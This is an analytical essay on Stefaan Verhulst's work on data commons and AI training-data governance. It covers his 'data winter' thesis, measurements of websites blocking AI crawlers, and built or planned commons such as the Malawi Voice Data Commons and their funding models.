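# Stefaan Verhulst on data commons and the governance of AI training data

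## Who Stefaan Verhulst is and why he starts with data

Stefaan Verhulst is a researcher in data governance, the field that deals with who may collect data, who may use it and on what terms. He co-founded The GovLab in New York and The Data Tank in Brussels. For several years he has argued, usually with co-authors, that governing artificial intelligence has to begin with training data, the text, images, records and other material from which a model learns. Most public argument about AI instead concerns whether finished models are safe, whether they treat people fairly and who answers for their mistakes. In his view, a few companies hold too much of the training data, and access for everyone else is shrinking.

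He proposes two main remedies, data commons and data stewards. A data commons is a pool of data that its stakeholders govern jointly and make available on agreed terms for a public purpose. A data steward is a person or body whose job is to make responsible re-use of data happen across organisations. Re-use means using data for any purpose other than the one it was first collected for.

Verhulst has a background in media law. According to his official biography, The GovLab's *Stefaan Verhulst*, he held the UNESCO chair in communications law and policy at Oxford, co-founded a programme there in comparative media law, and spent more than a decade as chief of research at the Markle Foundation in New York. He is now a research professor at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, where The GovLab (short for Governance Laboratory) is based, and he edits the journal *Data & Policy*.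 The GovLab's staff both run projects with outside partners and write about them. *Reimagining Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zahuranec, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists UNICEF, UNESCO, the Wellcome Trust and Microsoft among its partners that year. The Data Tank works on re-using data for the common good and helps run courses for data stewards.

Much of the work on AI comes from the Open Data Policy Lab, which The GovLab runs with Microsoft. Microsoft announced the Lab in April 2020, in *Closing the data divide*, as part of a campaign for open data, which governments, researchers or others publish for anyone to use. Its reasoning was close to Verhulst's. By Microsoft's count, fewer than 100 companies were collecting more than half of the data that online interactions generate. Microsoft also supports the research itself. *The Third Wave of Open Data Toolkit* (Young, Zahuranec and colleagues,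 2021) thanks the company for supporting the Lab's work, and *A Fourth Wave of Open Data?* (Chafetz, Saxena and Verhulst, 2024) credits two Microsoft employees with helping to find its topic and secure its funding. Both were also among its peer reviewers.

In *A Q&A with Stefaan Verhulst*, an interview by GovLab fellow Akash Kapur (2025), Verhulst named the problems he considers most pressing. Sensors, satellites and phones produce more data every year, and nobody has settled who should get to use it. AI can now make sense of video, audio and social media posts, while most existing rules date from a time when data mostly meant spreadsheets. A few big companies control vast amounts of data that researchers, charities and even governments struggle to access. He calls this last problem data asymmetry, a gap between those who hold data and those who need it or are described by it. In *Data Collaboratives*,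 Verhulst (2023) treats it as scarcity amid plenty, and most of what he has proposed since tries to address it.

### How an AI system uses data

"Data for AI" can mean different things. In March 2025 Hannah Chafetz, Andrew Zahuranec and Verhulst published a guide to setting up data commons, known as the Blueprint. The GovLab's *Launch* (2025), the post that announced it, distinguishes between data for training, adapting and augmenting an AI system. Suppose a town council wants a chatbot that answers residents' questions about rubbish collection.

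Training comes first, and the council has no part in it. A developer runs an enormous amount of text through a model, which adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well. This teaches the model English and general facts, such as that mattresses do not go in household bins. Volume and variety matter most at this stage. Chafetz and colleagues put the text behind ChatGPT-3.5 at about 570 gigabytes, and later models have used far more. The training text may include some of the council's own web pages without anyone at the town hall knowing.

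Adapting, often called fine-tuning, means training the finished model a little further on a small, specific collection of data. The council might use several thousand old enquiries and the answers its staff wrote. The model's internal numbers shift slightly, and the chatbot starts to answer as the council would. At this stage, the accuracy and balance of the data matter more than the amount. If nine in ten of the old enquiries are about missed collections, the chatbot may give poor answers about how to get rid of asbestos.

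Augmenting leaves the model alone. When a resident asks about Thursday's collection, software searches the council's current timetable and places the relevant lines in front of the model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. If the council corrects the timetable, the next answer can draw on the correction; if it withdraws the timetable, the model no longer has it to consult. (The vocabulary wobbles between documents. Chafetz and colleagues use "data augmentation" for making synthetic data, whereas Verhulst (2025), in *A Fourth Wave of Open Data?*, a set of slides, uses "augmentation" for retrieval, which is the sense here.)

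The distinction matters for governance because a data holder's control varies so much between the three. The council can change or remove its timetable at any moment, and it can refuse to hand over the old enquiries. But it has very little say over a web page that a developer copied two years ago and trained on, because the page no longer exists inside the model as a separate item that someone could remove. Official data also tends to suit looking things up better than pretraining, because much of it consists of tables, while pretraining needs large amounts of unstructured text, images or sound.

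### From open government data to generative AI

Verhulst was working on public access to data well before generative AI, and he describes its history as a series of waves, each meant to correct problems with the one before. He described the first three with Zahuranec and Andrew Young in a 2021 article for The Conversation, *What the drive for open science data can learn*.

The first wave was a response to official secrecy. Under freedom of information laws, a citizen could ask for a record and the government had to answer. In practice, the people who asked were mostly journalists, lawyers and activists, because asking took time, money and some idea of what to ask for. So in the second wave, in the 2000s, governments were meant to publish data by default, without waiting for requests. Activists in New York used city datasets to reveal improper ticketing by the police, and in Ghana open data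 helped smallholder farmers get better prices. But agencies tended to publish whatever they already had, often without knowing who would want it, and large national bodies found this easier than local ones did. Verhulst and Young (2016) had by then identified the need to match supply with demand in the subtitle of *Open Data Impact*, *When Demand and Supply Meet*.

A bigger gap was that neither wave covered privately held data. Phone companies have records of how people move around a city, and no freedom of information law covers them. Verhulst, Young and colleagues addressed this problem in 2020 in *The Emergence of a Third Wave of Open Data*. They proposed starting from a public need, finding whoever holds the relevant data, and negotiating with them. This is usually done through a data collaborative, in which organisations from different sectors share data to address a public problem.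 They need not publish anything. Young and colleagues describe forms ranging from open interfaces and pooled datasets to a company that does the analysis in-house and releases only the findings.

Verhulst gives several examples of data re-use. In Santiago de Chile, a group that included UNICEF, The GovLab and the research arm of the phone company Telefónica used telecom data to study how women and girls travel through the city, so that planners could take gender differences into account. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel Initiative watches for bad reactions to medical products. The agency sends its analysis programs to run on the local databases of companies such as Humana. Sentinel is probably the more instructive case, because it shows that re-use doesn't require anyone to hand over a copy of the data. These examples show that such projects are possible,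 but not that they usually last. Young and colleagues themselves warn that pilot projects in data re-use often fail to expand or to continue once leadership, priorities or funding change.

The fourth wave of open data involves generative AI. Chafetz and colleagues proposed it in 2024, with a question mark in the paper's title, in response to two problems. Much open data sits in formats that only people with technical skills can use, and a chatbot could let anyone ask about a census table in plain English. AI models also produce errors, which good sources held by governments and research institutes might reduce. They are fairly careful about this second benefit, noting that people who receive an answer with its source attached will not necessarily check the source.

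Verhulst has since become less tentative about the fourth wave. Zahuranec and colleagues report that he opened the Lab's September 2025 summit by outlining its emergence. In the same remarks, he warned of a "data winter", his name for a period in which access to data for public purposes shrinks. The GovLab's *Why Responsible Data Access will determine the Future of AI* (2025) presents data commons as the way to unlock data for this wave.

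Leigh Dodds, who writes about data infrastructure, thinks the fourth wave is a mistake. In *“AI-Ready Data” is the wrong framing*, Dodds (2025) responds to a paper by Verhulst, Zahuranec and Chafetz that made readiness for AI the defining feature of the new wave. Dodds first objects that the waves describe open government data, while open data in science has separate and older roots. This is right about the later paper, which extended the waves beyond government data. The 2021 article had kept the two apart, presenting the waves as a history of government data from which scientists might learn.

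Dodds also has more fundamental objections. Publishing "for AI" repeats the error of the second wave, which Dodds paraphrases as "if we do this thing, the magic will happen". It also asks public bodies, many of them short of money to serve their existing users, to do extra work for some of the world's best-funded companies, which could reasonably pay for their own data preparation. Dodds would rather the movement built on the closer cooperation between publishers and users that began in the third wave.

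I find the point about cost hard to dismiss, at least for training. It is weaker in the example above, where the council tidies its timetable so that its own chatbot can read it.

*Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) traces a further difficulty to open data policy's old assumption that publishers could more or less see who was using their data and what for. Once a dataset is used in a training run, its publisher can't follow what happens to it or easily object.

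### Data governance as "bedrock"

Verhulst and Schüür (2023) argue that AI governance should start with data, which is a stronger claim than that AI needs good data. They make the case in *Six reasons why Data Governance is the bedrock for AI Governance*, an essay for UNICEF, where Friederike Schüür works. Some of their reasons are stronger than others. One is that data governance covers the whole life cycle of data, of which AI is a part. This is close to true by definition, because a life cycle defined broadly enough includes most software. Another is that data governance doesn't depend on any particular technology. That should help it last, but it also means that its rules will include little about what is specific to AI.

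The strongest reason to start with data is that data governance deals with problems an AI system would otherwise inherit from its data. If a hospital's records leave out people who could not afford care, a model trained on those records will have little information about them, and adjusting the model afterwards does not add the missing data.

Verhulst restated the thesis in April 2026 in *Data Governance in the AI Era*, an essay on ten shifts in the field. Several of them bear directly on training data, beginning with what counts as data. Governance developed around surveys and administrative tables, which have a known collector and a known population. Large language models learn from text that developers scrape from the web, so it is often unclear where a passage came from, whether its author agreed, who owns the copyright and whose writing is missing. Model output now ends up in training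 sets too, and Verhulst points to the risk of model collapse, in which models that learn from other models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of what people wrote. He sees a use for synthetic data, which imitates the patterns in real records. It can replace records too sensitive to share or fill gaps where a group is under-represented, but it can also amplify the biases of the original.

Researchers have long worked to the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Verhulst also wants to add a second R, for "Ready for AI". Dodds had complained that the 2025 paper never really defined this, and that FAIR already covered most of it. The 2026 essay specifies that this requires metadata that machines can interpret, better records of where data came from, assessments of bias and representativeness, and alignment with responsible AI practice.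 This partly answers the complaint about definition but does less to answer the one about overlap, since good metadata was always part of FAIR.

Licensing is changing too. Creative Commons licences, which let authors permit re-use of their work in advance, were not designed with AI training in mind. In his essay, Verhulst points to newer tools such as "cc-signal", which lets a holder state in machine-readable form whether and how others may train on a work. He describes this as a move from fixed permissions towards signals of preference. However, a signal on its own binds only the developers who choose to respect it. Public participation and new institutions such as data commons are also changing who gets a say.

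Verhulst calls the usual attention to models "necessary" but incomplete, and *Toward AI Governance That Works*, which he wrote with Schüür, calls for governing inputs and outputs as a single system. So he wants rules for data to supplement rules for models, not replace them. He argues that AI systems are only as reliable, equitable and effective as their data. This is best read as a claim that poor data limits what a system can do well, not that good data guarantees it will behave.

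Even if the council's timetable has no errors and the model's training data is fully documented, the chatbot might still invent a collection day when the search finds nothing, or help someone write a convincing scam letter in the council's name. Two developers can also start from the same data and produce models that behave differently, because they rewarded different behaviour in training. Model governance still has to cover testing before release, limits on use, monitoring and liability for harm.

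I think who holds the data is a better reason to start with it than AI's dependence on it. Libraries, hospitals, statistical offices and local communities have no say in how a company designs its models, but some of them hold data the company wants and can set conditions before sharing it. They have much less leverage over material that developers have already copied. The GovLab observes that there can be no AI systems without data, but the same is true of chips and electricity, so dependence alone doesn't show that data should come first.

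## Why Verhulst thinks access to data is shrinking

Verhulst's two claims about access to data need different evidence. Evidence from a single point in time could show data asymmetry. His "data winter" claim is that outsiders are losing access they used to have, so testing it requires comparing access over time.

### Five data asymmetries

Verhulst and Young (2022), in *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science*, sorted the gaps by who holds the data and who goes without:

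- Business to consumer: companies keep their customers' browsing and purchase histories, and the customers may not know they gave them up.
- Business to business: a few large companies combine search, location and spending data on a scale that a new competitor can't match.
- Business to government: companies hold data that would help officials plan services. A European Commission expert group, of which Verhulst was a member, found that partnerships to share it were mostly isolated and short-lived.
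- Government to citizen: agencies sit on records that taxpayers funded. New York City tried to close this gap with a 2012 law requiring its agencies to publish data on a single portal.
- Business to science: researchers can't get at company data, often because the company fears for its trade secrets or its users' privacy. The location data firm Cuebiq is an exception. Since 2017 it has given researchers anonymised records of people's movements, which MIT used for an atlas of inequality.

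These gaps give power to those who hold the data. The company with the most data can learn things its rivals can't, which keeps newcomers out of the market. In science, the data holder often decides what anyone can study. Verhulst and Young note that companies in research partnerships usually help choose the researchers and approve how the data is used, which raises doubts about their influence on the findings. A social media company can also decline to take part in a study it dislikes, such as one on teenage depression. Even people who get access to data sometimes lack the skills or computers to use it. Verhulst and Young add that inequalities between rich and poor countries can make all of these problems worse.

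The list only partly fits AI training. Its business entries describe companies that hold data other people want, but with training data, the AI company often wants data held by newspapers, libraries or volunteers. AI companies have usually obtained this data by copying public web pages, and the holders' response to that is a large part of the data winter.

### Who is closing the data

Verhulst introduced the term "data winter" in February 2024, in *Are we entering a Data Winter?*. It alludes to the "AI winters", earlier periods when interest in AI research and funding for it declined. In a data winter the data still exists, but it is "frozen and immobilized". His first examples were social media data that researchers could no longer get, climate data passing into private hands and a decline in open data policy.

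A fuller paper by Verhulst lists eight forces behind the decline in access. They are easier to follow when grouped by who is restricting access. He gives many of the examples in *Why We Need a Carnegie Moment for the Age of AI*, an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank.

Two of the forces come from governments. Some have cut back on open data, and portals have lost funding or shrunk. Others, worried about sovereignty, have passed laws that keep data inside national borders. Verhulst lists these laws under geopolitical fragmentation and thinks they hamper joint work on problems such as pandemics.

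Technology companies have closed off data because it is worth money. Twitter (now X), Meta and Reddit once let researchers collect posts through public interfaces. All three have since shut these interfaces or begun charging heavily for them.

Three of the forces come largely from universities, archives and news organisations, which mostly act out of caution. Institutions have become more averse to risk in general. Research data, such as the environmental records that climate modellers need, has gone behind paywalls and restrictive licences. And fear of AI companies, which Verhulst calls "generative AI-nxiety", has led data holders to block crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) and to restrict even material that isn't sensitive.

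The remaining two of the eight causes are the scarcity of good training data and the risk that synthetic data will replace real data. Neither involves anyone closing off access. Scarcity looks more like a result of the other causes than a separate one, so the eight are not independent, although scarcity does give data holders a reason to raise their prices. In *It Was the Best of Times, It Was the Worst of Times*, Verhulst also counts synthetic data among the reasons for hope, along with privacy technologies and data commons.

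The remedy depends on why access was restricted. Money would reopen a defunded portal, but it wouldn't reassure a university whose lawyers fear a breach. Access laws don't seem to be enough either. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a route to platform data, yet a commentary published by the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) describes a data winter in Europe too, with access to private data for research declining in several fields.

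### The "weaponisation" of openness

In his October 2025 essay *The Weaponisation of Openness?*, Verhulst described how AI had changed the meaning of openness. Open-data campaigners wanted knowledge to reach everyone. In his account, AI companies then harvested public datasets, research repositories and web archives to train models that a few corporations now control. Openness, he argues, had become a justification for "a new kind of extraction".

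The comparison with mining is limited because copying a dataset doesn't use it up. But the holder still loses, because crawlers use bandwidth the holder has to pay for and send few readers back. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, which handles over 16 percent of internet traffic. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 for Anthropic's.

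Data holders responded by restricting access, usually through robots.txt, a small file in which a website asks particular crawlers to stay away. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that robots.txt can't distinguish between copying a page for training and indexing it for search, and that publishers who react against commercial crawlers often block archives and researchers as well. In one classification, more than a third of crawler requests came from bots that serve several purposes, so a site that blocks bots to prevent training may also drop out of search results.

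The companies that started the process are among the best able to cope with it, because they keep what they copied earlier and can pay for more. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, let in OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals but blocked its competitors. University laboratories can rarely afford such deals.

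Newcomers can still get some of the older data, though. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web text, more than 20 percent of the text gathered before 2024 came from sites that had since barred the crawler that collected it. Anyone can still download that collection, so the incumbents' advantage should be greatest for recent material and for whatever they copied privately.

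Verhulst's position is somewhat awkward, because he calls the data holders' reaction understandable but also counts it among the causes of the data winter. A newspaper that blocks every crawler also shuts out the historian who wanted to use its archive. He proposes access on agreed terms, which might include licences that require something in return.

### Seven signals, and some traffic lights in Taiwan

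The loop between harvesting and closure also appears in *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, which Adam Zable of The GovLab wrote with Verhulst in June 2026. Its evidence comes from two "forecasting studios", group discussions that The GovLab held in 2025 and 2026. The nineteen participants included senior people from the governments of Taiwan, Brazil and Germany, the World Bank, the OECD, Microsoft and Creative Commons. They named developments they thought important, discussed what caused them and tested each development against their own experience. Zable and Verhulst kept the themes that came up in both studios and from several kinds of institution, and merged those that overlapped.

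They settled on seven signals. Open data policy is under strain, machines are becoming the main users of data, and AI can infer information that nobody released. Data infrastructure is getting harder to pay for. Rules are fragmenting across institutions and countries, governments want more strategic control, and organisations need better reasons to share data.

Participants reported that in many places open data policies remain formally in force, but the political will behind them is gone. If they are right, counting policies would not reveal the decline in openness.

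Zable and Verhulst assign no probabilities to the signals and don't present them as forecasts. They also say that nineteen experts are not a representative sample, and that people in such groups tend to defer to high-status members and settle on whatever is worrying everyone at the time. The GovLab, which chose the participants and ran the sessions, had been warning of a data winter for some time. The study is decent evidence that senior practitioners share the worry, but it doesn't measure how much access has shrunk.

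The evidence for the signal about inference is a specific case from Taiwan, where a navigation app showed drivers accurate countdowns at red lights. The government kept the official timings on protected networks and had never released them. The company behind the app inferred them by combining location traces with patterns of where and when vehicles stopped.

The principle is simple enough. Suppose the queue at a junction starts moving at 8:00:00, again at 8:01:30 and again at 8:03:00. The light probably runs on a ninety-second cycle, so the next green is due at 8:04:30. A single car could mislead, since its driver might be looking at a phone, but with thousands of cars such errors matter much less. (Real signals often vary their timing with the traffic, which makes the sums harder.)

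This is a problem for any scheme that controls access to data, including a data commons. Such schemes set conditions on who may use a dataset, for what purpose, and whether they may pass it on. The company never asked for the dataset, so it never agreed to any conditions. Better security on the government's network would have made no difference. Limits on the use of drivers' location traces might have, but the city didn't control those.

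Traffic lights are a fairly harmless case because anyone could time one with a stopwatch, but location traces can also reveal who visits a clinic or when a building stands empty. Zable and Verhulst conclude that ownership still matters, but that governance must also address who an inference affects, who can audit or challenge it, and what redress is available. These are mostly rules about use. The case arguably strengthens the argument about asymmetry while weakening one of the remedies, because the organisations best able to infer what others withhold already have millions of traces.

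### How far the web has closed

Independent researchers have measured the closing of websites to AI crawlers, one part of the data winter, quite well. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the standard baseline, audited 14,000 web domains behind three large public training datasets. In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the text came from sites that fully blocked at least one of the main AI or archiving crawlers. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7 percent. Among the largest and best-maintained sources, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year.

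In September 2025 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites and found that 10.6 percent fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Among the top thousand, 25.2 percent did. Blocks on Google's search crawler had stayed flat since 2023, so sites were objecting to AI rather than to crawlers in general. Of the news sites that a media-rating service judged highly factual, 55 percent blocked GPTBot, compared with 4 percent of the least factual. A model developer who respects these blocks is therefore left with a less factual selection of news.

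The newest figures are much lower. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million German, Polish, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian sites in October 2026. Between 0.7 percent (Germany) and 3.8 percent (the Czech Republic) had opted out of AI training. Lawenda counted ordinary sites as well as popular ones, so the lower figures don't show that the web has reopened. In each country, the popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. The three audits count different things and don't form a single trend. Together, they suggest that most of the web is still open and that closure is most common among the sites developers probably value most.

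Even Lawenda's figures are probably too low. The lists of sites came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that maintains a public web archive, and sites that block its crawler rarely appear in its records. In a random sample from the Slovak registry, 4.3 percent of sites opted out, compared with 2.9 percent on the Slovak list from Common Crawl. Some sites also block crawlers through their network provider, which does not show up in the files Lawenda collected. Cloudflare, one such provider, has asked new customers since July 2025 whether they want to block crawlers.

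Lawenda found that settings a platform or hosting company had switched on by default produced 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 percent of the Slovak ones. Nearly all of these came from the online shop platform Shoptet, which seems to have introduced its setting in August or September 2026. Without it, the Czech rate would have been 0.8 percent. Verhulst describes holders who close their data because they are anxious about AI, but many Czech shopkeepers may not know that they have closed theirs.

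These blocks also affect people other than AI companies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5 percent of the top million sites block Common Crawl, which academic researchers use as well as AI developers. This is probably the best-measured evidence for Verhulst's claim that the public interest suffers when data holders defend themselves against commercial scraping.

But all of this concerns one of his eight forces. The evidence on government portals, research archives and company data consists of examples from his essays, some of them convincing, and expert opinion from the 2026 study. The timing of the decline is also unclear. Zahuranec and colleagues write that open data initiatives and access policies "began to slow" in 2025, but Verhulst had already reported a decline in policy activity in early 2024.

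### Rapid progress during a data winter

AI's rapid improvement seems at odds with the claim that access to data is shrinking. *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*, an essay on AI and online communities, anticipates this objection, predicting that people will see online communities suffer while models get better and will conclude that the communities' data never mattered much, or no longer does.

An experiment by Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), reported in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, gives the objection some support. They trained one small model on FineWeb-Edu and another on the same collection without the sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8 percent of the text. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first model averaged 42.5 percent and the second 42.8 percent. Removing another 1,158 news publishers made almost no difference, probably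 because other sites repeat what newspapers report.

The results were worse in specialised fields. Leaving out the blocked medical sites noticeably reduced medical knowledge. Both models in the main comparison were trained on the same amount of text, 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the experiment tested the loss of particular sources, not a general shortage of text.

Verhulst answered the objection in April 2026 in *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a post about Stanford University's annual AI Index. He accepts that AI is booming but replies, in part, that the boom may be "running on finite fuel". He cites projections that developers could exhaust good human-written text between 2026 and 2032, and the Index's finding that synthetic data hasn't fully replaced real data in pretraining. This is a forecast, and models have kept improving quickly since he made it. Running out of text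 is also a separate problem from closure, because a developer who had already used every public page would run short of new text even if no website had ever blocked a crawler.

His other reply is better. He describes an "asymmetric acceleration", in which a small group of companies moves fast while researchers, public bodies and smaller organisations face higher barriers. The leading companies can still make progress under these conditions, so a new model's test scores aren't evidence that an epidemiologist can still get mobility data.

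The speed of AI progress therefore can't confirm or refute the data winter. The evidence has to come from what data outsiders can use. Verhulst points out that the AI Index doesn't track this systematically, and he suggests what it might measure, such as how much access independent researchers have to training data and what legal barriers limit sharing between sectors. In making these sensible suggestions, he in effect admits that nobody has yet measured most of the decline in access.

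Such measurements would need to cover more than one year. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* estimates that AI has used less than 0.01 percent of the world's data, and that companies, governments and individuals hold most of the rest. OpenMined develops ways to use private data without copying it, so it has an interest in making this argument. Measuring data by volume also gives more weight to an hour of security camera footage than to a library of books. Even if the estimate is right, it supports the claim about data asymmetry but not the claim about a data winter, because data that outsiders could never use, such as hospital records, doesn't show that access has shrunk.

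## How a data commons for AI is meant to work, and what has been built

A data commons has three parts: pooled data, shared rules and a public purpose. The data comes from several holders or from many individual contributors. Verhulst, Davis and Schroeder, in *Data Commons*, present this as a "third way" for data that holders would otherwise lock up or leave unprotected. (Burton Davis is a lawyer at Microsoft, and Andrew Schroeder works for the aid organisation Direct Relief.)

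Suppose the town council with the rubbish collection chatbot wants to share its old enquiries. If it posts them online for anyone to use, that is open data, and the council has no further say in what people do with them. If it sells them to one AI developer, that is a private deal in which the two parties settle the terms and nobody else gets the data. If forty councils pool their enquiries and a board that includes residents decides which uses to permit, that is a data commons.

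In practice the categories overlap. Wikipedia's text is open for anyone to copy, but volunteers govern what goes into it. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) treats it as a commons. The shared rules of a commons can therefore cover contributions, access or both. If they cover only contributions, members have no control over who trains on the data.

### The Blueprint, worked through in Malawi

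Chafetz, Zahuranec and Verhulst wrote their March 2025 Blueprint for organisations that hold data, such as libraries, universities and charities. The GovLab divides the work into four modules: mapping demand and supply, participatory governance, building the commons, and assessing it.

The Malawi Voice Data Commons is a well-documented attempt to do all this from scratch. It is a planned phone service that would let rural Malawians report emergencies in their own languages and keep the recordings to train speech software in those languages. A team at New York University's Peace Research and Education Program leads the project, with partners including the UN Development Programme and the Mozilla Foundation. The team doesn't mention the Blueprint in its public accounts, but the project fits the Blueprint's modules well.

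Mapping begins with a public problem. Organisers work out what data an AI system would need to help, who holds that data, and whether it would be used to train, adapt or augment a model. The Blueprint includes two lists, one of data types and one of public-interest uses and the people each would involve. Organisers should finish with a sketch of a prototype that reflects what those people need.

Malawi clearly needs better emergency reporting, but the data to build it is scarce. When Cyclone Idai struck in 2019, rural communities couldn't report what was happening to them and stayed cut off for days, according to NYU Tandon's *The New Commons Challenge proves the power of data collectives*. Marine Collins Ragnet, who leads the project, told a workshop in June 2026 that existing AI has a limited ability to understand Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language. The team therefore has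 to create much of its data pool, and it has started by training university students to collect recordings. It will use these to adapt Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The original plan also covered Chitumbuka and Chiyao, but University of Malawi's *UNIMA Joins Global Partners to Develop AI-Powered Emergency Reporting Platform* (2026) describes a system for Chichewa alone. For now, that leaves out many people in the cyclone-prone south who speak Chiyao at home.

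In the governance module, the people with a stake in the data design the rules together and write them into a formal agreement. Most obviously, they need to settle who may use the data, for what, and who can refuse. *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* (2026), from the Portulans Institute, where Ragnet is a senior fellow, gives the fullest account of the team's plans. Committees headed by traditional leaders, with women's and youth representatives, religious leaders and teachers, would meet monthly to review how people use the system. Callers could give consent by voice or with the help of picture cards. Communities would own their data and could ask for its deletion at any time.

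Some of this participation has already happened. At the June workshop, traditional leaders, political parties, faith groups and disability organisations helped choose which kinds of emergency the system should handle, before its specifications were final.

The team can erase a recording from the pool, but undoing its influence on Whisper would probably mean retraining the model without it. Chiefs head the committees and also have a large role in allocating land in rural Malawi. The organisers expect reports of land disputes and corruption as well as floods and violence, so some callers could be complaining about the chiefs themselves. The public accounts don't explain who would handle such a call.

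Once there is an agreement, building the commons means providing servers, staff and reasons for everyone to keep taking part. In Malawi, a caller would dial a toll-free number from any phone. Software on a local server would detect urgent words and alert responders at once. A more advanced model at NYU would process the recording later, when the university's computers were less busy, and the result would be added to the dataset. Under the plan, Malawian universities would own the equipment by 2027 and the government would pay the running costs. But the University of Malawi's report on the June workshop still described what the platform would do "once operational".

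In the last module, organisers find out whether the commons is working and change it if it isn't. Malawi Voice has no results to assess yet. The Portulans Institute wrote in January 2026 of the service "reducing emergency response times from 72 to 6 hours", but the service isn't running, so the figure is best read as a target. The public accounts also lack a budget, the text of a governance agreement and an error rate for Chichewa speech. The error rate may matter most to callers, because help might not be sent if the software misses the word for "flood".

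### Libraries for data

Malawi Voice would serve one country and mainly one purpose. In *Why We Need a Carnegie Moment for the Age of AI*, Verhulst proposes something broader and more permanent. Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, spent almost $60 million on 2,509 public libraries, and Verhulst wants modern equivalents that would select, maintain and share datasets for public-interest AI. Consortia from several sectors would run these data libraries. They would give priority to people who currently can't get data, such as researchers and public-interest groups, while open data gives everyone the same access.

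Verhulst hopes that smaller developers will use the libraries to build models unlike those of the big companies, and that outside researchers will be able to do more safety testing. He says the libraries would need privacy rules, checks for bias and common technical standards, and would have to serve local needs while cooperating internationally.

Verhulst's model for a data commons is the Institutional Data Initiative at Harvard, which has published nearly a million public domain books in a form ready for AI training. It shows that a library can do this, but it is less clearly a model of independence because Microsoft and OpenAI fund it, as the Open Data Policy Lab notes.

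Carnegie paid for library buildings, but he generally required the town to provide a site and promise money every year to run the library. Verhulst doesn't say who would commit to funding a data library each year.

### What exists so far

By August 2025 The GovLab had collected 60 examples of data commons that can support AI, from more than 20 countries. The GovLab's *Data Commons for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes some of them, including an Indian hub with data for all 22 of the country's official languages and a European platform for cancer images. The GovLab analyzed the whole collection in *The Data Commons Landscape* (2025). The largest group (34 percent) deals with culture, language and knowledge, and only 13 of the 60 began specifically as efforts to advance AI. The GovLab searched in English, so it probably missed many others, and it has since found more than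 70.

The collection is also broader than the definition. It includes FineWeb 2, a large multilingual set of web text from Common Crawl. The people who wrote that text have no part in governing the dataset. The collection also includes open data on public procurement in Spain. The repository is therefore better evidence that organisations are sharing data useful for AI than that communities are governing it together.

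In April 2025 the Open Data Policy Lab opened the New Commons Challenge, which offered two awards of $100,000, one for a new commons and one for improving an existing commons. The GovLab's *Signals of Demand* (2025) counts 173 submissions, of which 154, from 51 countries, were eligible. Two-thirds of the eligible entries (103) proposed a new commons, and the other 51 wanted to improve one. About 75 dealt only with local decision-making and 69 with humanitarian response, which leaves about ten unexplained. The entries show interest in data commons, but they don't show how many applicants would go ahead without the prize money.

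Malawi Voice won the award for a new commons, so one of the two awards went to a team at the university that houses The GovLab. The judges, however, came from technology, civil society, academia and international organisations, according to the Open Data Policy Lab's *Building The Future Of Public Interest AI* (2025).

The other winner was the Amazon Rainforest Evolution Index, from the CERTI Amazônia Institute in Brazil. It already combines official statistics with land-use data to track soybean farming, cattle ranching and the state of the forest. The institute wants the results to be clear enough for residents to see what is happening in their own municipality. This is useful work, but it relies on data from established sources, and the public descriptions include much less about shared governance than those of Malawi Voice. They also give no figures on who uses the index or whether it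 has changed any decisions.

In 2026 the Lab changed its approach. With Microsoft and UNESCO, it launched an incubator for Indigenous languages and culture, which took applications from 18 June to 14 August. Open Data Policy Lab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* explains that many Challenge proposals were promising but not ready to operate or attract investment. The incubator will give five or six teams six months of workshops and mentoring. It won't create any commons itself, but teams will leave with a proposal to show to funders. Given the timetable, the first proposals can't be ready before 2027.

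Applicants must commit to sharing any benefits with Indigenous communities, and a panel of Indigenous experts reviews the proposals. According to the application form, *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures*, people who aren't Indigenous can also apply if they can show a trusted relationship with a community and provide a letter of support.

### Who pays

Hannah Chafetz compared ten commons in the Open Data Policy Lab's *Emerging Funding and Business Models for Data Commons*. Governments fund some of them. All of Us, an American health research programme, received $1.5 billion over ten years under a law that took effect in 2016. Mozilla's Common Voice, a collection of voice recordings, depends on grants and donations. MLCommons, which publishes datasets for AI research, charges membership fees but waives them for academics and small start-ups. INSIGHT, a British collection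 of 35 million eye images, bases its charges on the researcher's planned project, including the project's potential commercial value. Chafetz doesn't judge whether any of these arrangements work well or will last.

The best cost estimates are for a proposal, not yet built in full, to pool the millions of scanned, out-of-copyright books held by European libraries, many of which Google digitised. Paul Keller, co-founder of the think tank Open Future, put the cost at €500,000 to €750,000 a year in its *Outline for a European Books Data Commons* (2025). His later feasibility study, Open Future's *European Books Data Commons* (2026), gives a less precise total of "well below €1 million" a year. That would cover four or five staff and storage, with storage costs rising to about €90,000 a year. Extracting the text again with newer software would add a one-off cost of €241,000 to €2.36 million. A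 pilot with 50,000 books would cost about €75,000.

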